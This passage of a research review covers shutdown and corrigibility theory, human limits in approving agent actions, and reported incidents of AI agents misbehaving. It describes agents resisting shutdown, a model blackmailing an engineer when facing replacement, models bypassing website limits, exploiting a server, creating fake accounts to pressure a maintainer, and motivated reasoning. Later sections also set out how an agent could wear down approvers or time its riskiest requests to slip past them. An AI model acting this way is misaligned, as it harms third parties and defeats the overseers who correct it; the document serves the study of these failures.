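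Whether interruptions teach the robot to stay indoors depends on its learning rule. Suppose carrying a box in from outside is worth 10, sorting indoors is worth 6, and people interrupt half of the trips, which are then worth 0. Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from what the robot actually does next, including interruptions, so the estimate is 5 and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning uses the best action available outside, whether or not the robot gets to take it, so the estimate is 10 and the robot keeps going out.

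Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when it is not interrupted. They prove that Q-learning already has this property, provided the agent still tries every action often enough, and that Sarsa has it after a small change. The result holds for any reward, so the agent and user do not need a shared payoff. It assumes that the agent complies, since an interruption in this model replaces the agent's action with another.

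Ignoring interruptions can reduce a learner's reward. The Q-learning robot goes outside and averages 5 because of the rain, although it could have had 6 by staying in. This loss is acceptable if people interrupt the robot mainly during training and don't want their corrections to distort what it learns. A more serious limit is that the proof covers the learner's incentives but not its communication with people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) objects that utility indifference and interruptibility both remove some of the incentives around shutdown without ensuring honesty or that any new agents will also accept shutdown.

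### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt's own proposal is a test of behaviour. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

- *Obedience.* If the human asks it to shut down, it does so fully, including any agents it has created.
- *Vigilance.* The agent behaves in such a way that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse for her on average than stopping it.
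- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down would not leave her worse off on average than a neutral level, which they set at 0.

They prove that such an agent never has a negative expected value for the human. She asks it to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and it obeys, so when she lets it continue, the result is at least as good as stopping. Its expected value is therefore at least that of always stopping, which is 0 or more because the agent is cautious.

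The caution requirement is meant to exclude agents that make themselves indispensable. Suppose an assistant keeps the only copy of its user's calendar, so she would lose 50 by turning it off and 10 by leaving it on. A vigilant user would leave it on and lose 10, and the assistant would still count as obedient because she never asked it to shut down.

None of the conditions mention the agent's own payoff, so the theorem needs neither a shared payoff nor the assumption that the agent has no interest in control. The obedience condition explicitly assumes compliance, while the vigilance condition only partly covers truthfulness. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent which ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. Their definition seems looser than that, because it judges the user's requests by what she knows. In the invitation example, if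 the assistant never says which invitations clash with something important, accepting them all is worth 2 to her on average, so a vigilant user lets it do so. The theorem holds because 2 is above 0, but she would have had 8 if the assistant had told her about the clashes.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the conditions allow other forms of manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the total effect is good enough that a vigilant human would not stop it. They also concede that the test needs constant supervision, which may be impractical. However, people can apply it without access to the agent's internal workings and without assuming that the agent maximises anything.

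The alternative is an agent that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks it to. This gives the user much less control. A chatbot could manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction, do the opposite of what she says, and still meet this requirement, because it has worked out what she really wants.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that would have no preference about how long they run and would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent might prefer an hour with ten paperclips to an hour with five, but it would have no preference between an hour with ten paperclips and two hours with a million. Thornley defines these terms by behaviour, so that an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

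Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If someone is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one of them settles the choice. Thornley's agent still lacks a preference however much one option improves, so its preferences are incomplete. This design doesn't need to keep two values equal, as utility indifference does.

#### From random choice to allowing shutdown

Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between two definite lengths of time before shutdown. Whatever it does, it might be shut down early or late, so it chooses between different sets of odds. This is his reply to the worry that choosing at random is dangerous because the agent might resist shutdown half the time.

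An agent with no preference about how long it runs would not give anything up to change its odds of running for longer or shorter. Thornley illustrates this principle with a free ice cream. A wheel picks the flavour, and if you have no preference between the flavours, you would not pay the seller a dollar to change the wheel's odds.

Thornley tests the idea on an agent that cares only about paperclips.

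| | Shut down early | Shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it always allows shutdown. Thornley proves that this holds for any goal, as long as resisting leaves the agent worse off at each length. The proof does not need a shared payoff, and it implies that any interest the agent has in keeping control is too weak to act on when acting would leave it worse off in this way.

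Because the theorem covers only resistance to shutdown that takes effort, it does not rule out an effortless lie that would delay shutdown. If a faster route to the agent's goal also happens to bypass the off switch, the agent will take it. The same kind of route defeated Carey's version of utility indifference. However, the agent would not use any resources to hide the route in order to run for longer, which would give overseers one advantage.

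#### Objections about rationality and usefulness

Some critics argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited through a series of trades that lead it to pay for something it could have had for nothing. A capable agent might protect itself by completing its preferences, which would remove the safety benefit of leaving them incomplete. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Philosophers may call this irrational in some cases, but it only has to be possible for engineering purposes. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against a related claim, that such agents will follow plans that are worse than others available to them.

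Thorstad questions how useful the agent would be. He compares it to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail. An agent that ignores how its actions affect its running time may similarly give up a great deal. If a short run collects one coin and a long run collects 100, the agent will still choose the short run half the time and average 50.5 coins. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax, and doubts that the evidence for shutdown resistance justifies it.

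Thornley anticipated the comparison. The tax-dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, but the agent has no corresponding preference between a long run and a short one. This defends the agent's consistency but doesn't answer Thorstad's practical point, because the user may well have that preference. For instance, if a calendar assistant's licence expires at noon, the user would want the assistant to spend a minute renewing it. She could make the renewal part of the task, so that the assistant scores higher for doing it however long it runs, but she would have to think of such cases in advance.

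#### Training for neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tried to train this property into four language models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. Each question let the model choose when it would be shut down and how good its work would be. The reward fell each time a model repeated a shutdown time, which encouraged it to vary the time while always delivering the better work. After training, the models did this fairly well on new kinds of task.

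The researchers then gave the models a choice they had not seen in training. In one example, a model had a 65 per cent chance of early shutdown, with a legal summary scoring 3, and a 35 per cent chance of late shutdown, with a summary scoring 9. It could lower the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the scores would then be 1 and 7. This would raise the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, although the summary would be worse whether shutdown came early or late. A model with the property Thornley describes would always decline.

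Models with ordinary training gave something up to change the odds of shutdown in 86 to 98 per cent of their answers. After the new training, the figure was 66 to 93 per cent, depending on the model, and 45 to 73 per cent when the gain from changing the odds was small. The models still nearly always took actions that improved their work at one or both lengths, so the effect was not just general randomness. They did so even when those actions also changed the odds of shutdown, as the theory allows.

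The training therefore brought all four models closer to the behaviour in the proof, but they remained far from it. The proof assumes agents that satisfy its conditions exactly, so we can infer little from it about agents that satisfy them most of the time. The experiment also measured usefulness only for a given running time, so it did not test Thorstad's objection, which Cullen and colleagues plan to test next.

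*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with ranked values, where no amount of a lower value makes up for a loss in a higher one. Its machine still aims to satisfy human preferences, so unlike Thornley's design, it relies on a shared payoff.

### Ranked objectives

Scerri and colleagues also used ranking to make prohibitions override expected utility, and some designs for corrigible agents apply it to shutdown. The agent in *Absolutist AI* (2023) would prefer that nobody pressed its shutdown button, but its duties not to interfere with the button and to comply outrank that preference, so nobody has to balance the value of being on against the value of being off. *Absolutist AI* acknowledges that such an agent will look for loopholes in its duties, as the calendar assistant did at 4.59.

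Nayebi's design has five objectives in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding actions with large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. It uses the partially observable off-switch game, with messages added. The agent scores +1 on deference if it proposes an action and waits, and −1 if it acts immediately or switches itself off. Each objective has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough to preserve the order.

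Suppose deference has a weight of 300, the task has a weight of 1, and the other objectives score the same whether or not the assistant asks. By accepting an invitation without asking, the assistant that fills the calendar gains 1 on the task and loses 600 on deference, so it asks. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for the human, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages, whatever each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes. The task payoff can reward anything within a fixed limit, so it does not need to match the user's. If acting at once were worth 1,000 more on the task, that gain would outweigh the loss of 600, and the designers would have to raise the weights.

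Three of the cooperative assumptions have in effect become objectives or rules of the game. Truthfulness is an objective, the weight on deference outweighs any interest in control, and the game carries out the human's decision once the agent has waited. The truthfulness objective requires only that the agent's statements be true, so an assistant that describes an invitation as "a meeting on Tuesday" fully satisfies it, whether or not the assistant knows about a clash. To show that the human benefits, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution as assumptions. Here too, the benefit is only that the human's expected result is not negative.

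The chief difficulty is getting an agent to have these objectives. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, and shows that the chance of a violation stays within a limit if the agent learns each objective with only a small error. Nayebi regards the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of good data and generalisation. That may understate the difficulty, because misalignment often arises from this problem. For example, an assistant could learn to count any question it asks as deference, even one it words to get a yes. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever resist correction, although an efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps.

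Strategy H, always waiting for the user, does great harm when she is slow to reply. In Nayebi's single round she answers at once, so the problem does not arise. An agent that ranks deference above the task will keep waiting however large the loss. A user could avoid some of the loss by giving permission in advance, for example to postpone a meeting after five minutes of silence but never to accept one. The assistant could still choose to ask when she is unlikely to answer, but it would gain only a postponement.

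## What humans can do with a decision once they receive it

An assistant that always asks before acting protects its user only if she decides well. The worked examples assumed either that the user at her desk answered in five minutes on average and was always right, or that she erred at an invented rate. Researchers have measured how people perform when a machine hands them a decision, first with automated navigation and driving, and more recently with AI agents that write code. How quickly and how well people decide depends on what the machine was doing before it asked.

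### Taking over a task from a machine

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task that an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's decisions) could do for them. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on and what it implied, took longer to decide. How much control people had while the program was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people take in less when they watch a program choose a route than when they have to choose it themselves.

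Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing happens to people who supervise AI agents, and that long use also weakens the skills they need to step in. If so, the quality of a user's decisions changes over time, and designers can't rely on a single estimate of it. A handover rule that lets the agent decide nearly everything may gradually make the user worse at the few decisions she still receives.

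Research on partly automated cars provides the most detailed measurements of how quickly people respond. These cars drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the review found an average of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they have been doing something mentally demanding.

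The average takeover time is a poor guide to how long a driver needs, because a minority take much longer. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.4. One driver in 20 then needs more than about 5.5 seconds, twice the average.

A driver can also have both hands on the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time people take to get physically ready varies little between situations. The rest of the delay comes from drivers having to stop whatever else they were doing, take in the situation and predict what will happen next. A driver given too little time may react in a rush. Earlier warnings lead to slower but better takeovers, up to a point, though drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

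These findings matter for the time limit in a strategy such as H(5)A. Suppose the calendar assistant's user is right only four times in five if she answers within a minute, but always right if she spends five minutes looking into it. With the earlier figures, a one-minute answer is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and a five-minute answer is worth 7.5, compared with 6 if the assistant decides alone. Scerri and colleagues' formula can represent this, since it lets decision quality change with time, but designers would have to measure how quickly quality rises for calendar decisions because they can't get that figure from driving studies.

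### Checking an agent that usually works

People also check less carefully when an agent's work looks fine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in another third, and had a defect that the tests missed in the rest. They warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

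Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, although fixing a defect itself takes time. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

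A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The 1 of 11 comes from six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before it, so a larger study is needed to test whether the effect is real.

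### Routine approval

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless.

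Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic published these results to support making that reviewer the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. The decline over a session is still worrying, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier than the others from the start.

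Records from real projects show a slower change in the same direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. Approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, while the number of comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent. The submissions had not become smaller, and approval of code by human authors fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain the whole pattern better than another possibility, that reviewers learned the agents deserved more trust.

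Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action this way. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70 per cent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among those who did not, a difference that remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a warning about agents may do little to make users more careful.

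Even an attentive user could not properly judge some requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

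### What these errors do to the value of asking

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant, working from accurate descriptions in everyday language. The assistant took them through 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Yan designed seven of the actions to go beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to rule on every action allowed 94 per cent of the necessary ones and 40 per cent of the overreaching ones.

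Not all of those approvals were mistakes. About 88 per cent of these participants let the assistant call the airport unasked to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

| Study | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A defect that the supplied tests missed | 39% |
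| Yan | An action outside the task, in plain language | 60% |

Such rates could reduce the value of asking the user in the off-switch game, where the assistant proposes an invitation worth 10 or −30. Accepting without asking is worth 2 to her, and asking is worth 8 if she never errs. If she were as careful as Yan's participants, asking would be worth about 5.1. If she caught bad invitations as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and refused 3 per cent of good ones, it would be worth 2.6. If she caught them only at the rate the testers reached after 50 requests, it would be worth 2.06. Asking would then gain her only 0.06, which a slight inconvenience could outweigh, so even an assistant that shared her payoff would have almost no reason to ask.

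Yan also had 35 people write rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. Yan added some of these participants after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other group is weaker. But reserving a decision for later did not ensure that people would stop the agent.

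### Whether the agent's goals make a difference

Limits on human speed and attention should apply whatever an agent's goals are, because a driver still needs time to understand the road and a developer still needs time to read. People's behaviour can change if they suspect the agent, but it is unclear by how much. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though practice may account for some of the improvement.

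Error rates are less likely to carry over to strategic agents. They are averages over cases that arose in ordinary work or that researchers placed in a session. A strategic agent can choose which cases reach the user and when, whereas a well-meaning agent makes mistakes regardless of how attentive she is.

The variation within the studies suggests how much an agent could gain by choosing its moment. If Anthropic's figures held for real users, an agent with one harmful command to run could lower its chance of being stopped from 17 to 5 per cent by first asking for 50 harmless permissions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 75 per cent of the hidden defects in one task and 8 per cent in another, with about a dozen attempts at each. An agent that knew this would put its defects in the second kind of task. It would also do at least one task properly after a visible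 mistake. These are inferences, because no agent in either experiment was choosing its moment. The figures also leave out the effects of biased descriptions and of asking when the user is unlikely to reply.

An agent can also wear its user down by persisting. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the intended limit. Agents look for alternative routes by design, so this persistence does not require a hidden goal, but an agent with one could also use it to wear down its user.

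#### Automation that misleads on purpose

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, studied how 30 airline pilots responded in a flight simulator when an attacker made safety systems give false warnings. When false collision alerts kept coming, 26 pilots turned the alerts down, after an average of 4.5 false instructions, and 11 of them later switched the system off. The pilots knew the study concerned cyber attacks, but not which attacks to expect or when. Turning down the faulty alerts was reasonable, but it left the pilots with less protection against a real collision.

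A strategic agent could try something similar with permission requests. Without disobeying or lying to the user, it could ask about so many harmless actions that she turns the requests off. Many people already turn off some or all requests without such pressure. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either turned off permission checks or told its coding agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer.

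Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to exploit people's habits. They first built a model of human choices from the records of 484 people playing a simple game, in which each turn offered two squares and either could give a reward. They then trained the program against this model until it could steer the model's choices towards one of the squares. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could control only their timing.

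When 157 new people played, they chose the program's preferred square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations, the program tended to place the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it. The game gave people nothing to reason about, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about decisions on meetings or code. But the experiment shows that a program can learn to steer people from records of how they behave when nobody is steering them, and an agent's log of past approvals is that kind of record.

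The experiment also shows why totals can mislead an auditor, since both squares had the same number of rewards. An agent's requests could look reasonable on average while the harmful ones all arrived when the user was tired. A company could plant test requests, as Anthropic did, and estimate the user's performance against such an agent from her catch rate under the worst conditions the agent could create. For Anthropic's testers, that would mean planning for a catch rate of 5 per cent or less instead of 13.6 per cent. If separate software limited the number of requests in a session, the agent could no longer create the long sessions in which people caught the least.

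## How current AI agents behave when told to stop or to ask first

A strategic agent could save its riskiest requests for moments when its user is tired. Most of the evidence on whether current agents do anything like this dates from 2025 and 2026. These agents are large language models that work in a loop, reading text, writing out their reasoning and using tools such as a web browser. Researchers have ordered them to stop, threatened them with replacement, and given them tasks they couldn't finish within the rules. Developers have also recorded when agents pause on their own to ask.

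An agent that keeps working after being told to stop may have a settled goal, such as staying in operation, that it pursues across tasks whatever its instructions. It may instead be pursuing its current task too hard, or it may have misjudged the situation, for instance by mistaking a real order for part of an exercise. Clearer orders should help a lot if the agent is pursuing its task too hard, but they should do little if it has a settled goal that it ranks above obedience. Better information should correct a misjudgement. Researchers can therefore learn more by changing a few sentences in the prompt and running the agent again than by reading a single alarming transcript.

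### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a message warning that using the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

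Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models were told to complete a task and nothing suggested that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

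Suppose a model values finishing the problems at 5, following a shutdown order at w, and staying in operation for its own sake at s. It resists if 5 + s is greater than w. Rewording the order changes only w, so a model that complies once the order is clear may still value staying in operation, but not enough to outweigh the order.

According to Thorstad, a Google DeepMind team ran a follow-up in which it told three leading models that shutdown took priority and that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. None of them resisted, even when the team said that the shutdown would erase them and replace them with a more capable system. That threat should have given a model a new reason to resist if it had a strong interest in survival, but not if it was only trying to finish its maths problems.

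The experiments therefore show that agents failed to comply, most likely because they pursued their tasks too persistently when their orders were unclear. This is still a concern because an agent can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, as Omohundro's chess robot did. An agent that gets a new task every morning and resists interruption until it finishes would be hard to stop on any given day, even if none of its goals lasted until the next.

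The remaining disagreement is about how much protection clear instructions provide. If one sentence reliably makes an agent put shutdown above its task, designers can get something close to the ranked objectives that corrigibility researchers have tried to build. But that sentence covers only shutdown, so an agent still trying to finish the task could hide an error or avoid a reviewer, and someone would have to anticipate each of these behaviors. Ordinary users also write an instruction once, without testing several wordings.

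Thorstad adds that the maths task involved no significant harm, that it was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model out of thirteen. Those are good reasons to doubt the inference Thorstad is criticising, that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. They matter less to someone who just wants an assistant to stop when told. Developers have since replaced the three models that resisted most, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest.

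### Threats of replacement

In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional situation where emails hinted that a newer model would soon replace it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible for the replacement in 84 per cent of runs, even when it learned that the new model would have similar values.

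Blackmail relies on anticipating how the victim will respond, so Opus 4 was acting as a strategic agent in this test. Trying to complete its task explains this result less well than it explains the maths experiment, because a successor with similar values should do much the same work. It looks more like Opus 4 had an interest in keeping its position.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that the company now says newer models no longer show it. If that explanation is right, the model had learned a role that certain stories bring out, rather than a goal that it carries into every task. The difference would not help the engineer, but a role may be easier to train away than a goal.

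In a later set of case studies, Anthropic describes models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions. Some protected another model, some tried to influence an evaluation, and some steered a human co-worker. Their methods included altering records and hiding a code change, which violates the assumption that agents report truthfully. This behaviour comes closer to pursuing a goal separate from the user's than anything in the maths experiment. Anthropic collected the cases to give concrete examples of threats that had been abstract, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

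By contrast, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed cases of research sabotage by four models, even when they faced replacement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the tests. The models did often refuse tasks. An agent that openly refuses is not complying, but its user is much better off than if it had pretended to help, because she knows what has happened and can give the work to someone else. Because the models can recognise a test, the results are only limited evidence that they would not sabotage research in real use.

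### Working around restrictions

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of these actions as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given.

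In one case, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the university's server to complete the calculation. In two others, Mythos 5 obtained data normally available only for a fee. These are examples of excessive task pursuit. The user and the agent both wanted the calculation, but their payoffs differed over the means. The user presumably also wanted the agent to leave other people's servers alone, and the agent gave that little weight. A calendar assistant would be doing the same if it guessed a colleague's password to book the meeting its user had asked for.

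Other cases look more like poor judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but unintentionally submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Another model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The police received the tip as though a person had written it, and flagged it as spam. Anthropic found the submission more than two months later.

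Anthropic attributes the behavior partly to some training environments that rewarded models for getting around the limits on their tools. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or repairing these environments. An agent trained this way has learned to treat a restriction as an obstacle in the task. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. When the company tried its automatic blocking tools on the reported cases, they stopped every one, but this was an easy test because investigators had already found those cases.

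Such behaviour is rare as a share of what the models do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses by the model). But a long task can take hundreds of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01 per cent, the attempts were spread evenly and each task took 200 completions, about one task in 50 would include an attempt. The rate also excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

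### When evidence of harm made no difference

The most serious case began in July 2026, when UK AISI asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

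The maintainer was in much the same position as a user who receives a request for approval. Mythos 5 tried to get that approval by making it seem that several people wanted the request granted, which was both strategic and untruthful. In the usual account of the off-switch problem, an agent deceives the people who set its task, whereas Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger whose approval it needed to get the data.

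Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, finds the behaviour unsurprising because the models in UK AISI's test were supposed to attack something, had a route to the internet, and lacked their usual filters. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* left open whether the agent knew that its actions were real. If it didn't, the incident would be a case of poor judgement.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that possibility. During a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator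 in place of the internet. In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model whether an attack would do harm and whether it was in scope.

After about four pieces of information were added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. If the model had only misread its situation, it should have behaved differently once it read the situation correctly, so poor judgement can't be the whole explanation.

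A direct order had far more effect. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3 and 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would usually come from the user or the developer's standing instructions, and that a model may give less weight to a line in its own notes. Still, much as in the shutdown experiment, the model responded far more to orders than to consequences, as if its payoff depended on completing the task and obeying orders, and hardly at all on harm to others.

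#### Reasoning that leans one way

Mythos 5 often justified its attack by writing that the maintainer was a simulated character. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning, and Mythos 5 did it more than any other model they tested.

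Other models show the same gap between what they say and what they do. Six of the seven in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

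In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic had found similar behaviour in four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. Anthropic first said Claude appeared to have believed its targets were part of the simulation. It later withdrew this claim as too strong to base on what the model had written, and instead blamed a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

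The models in those incidents did not all fail in the same way:

- Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions when researchers made the signs of reality clearer, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was in scope because it shared a name with the fictional one. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed, as one would expect if the fault was mainly poor judgement.
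- An internal research model stopped when it realised that the internet was real. In most reruns, however, it continued.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Every strategy in the model of Scerri and colleagues assumes that the agent can transfer a decision to someone. As the last case shows, this is not always possible. An agent in a sealed test, with no one to ask and no way to give up, can only continue or do nothing.

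Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to conceal evidence, which makes a settled goal less likely. Weaker evidence suggests that the reports were not fully truthful. Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when researchers said that no outside observer would see its answer, and its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

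Biased reasoning can also mislead an overseer unintentionally. Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. Anthropic says its internal systems would also have immediately flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

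### Why newer models attacked less

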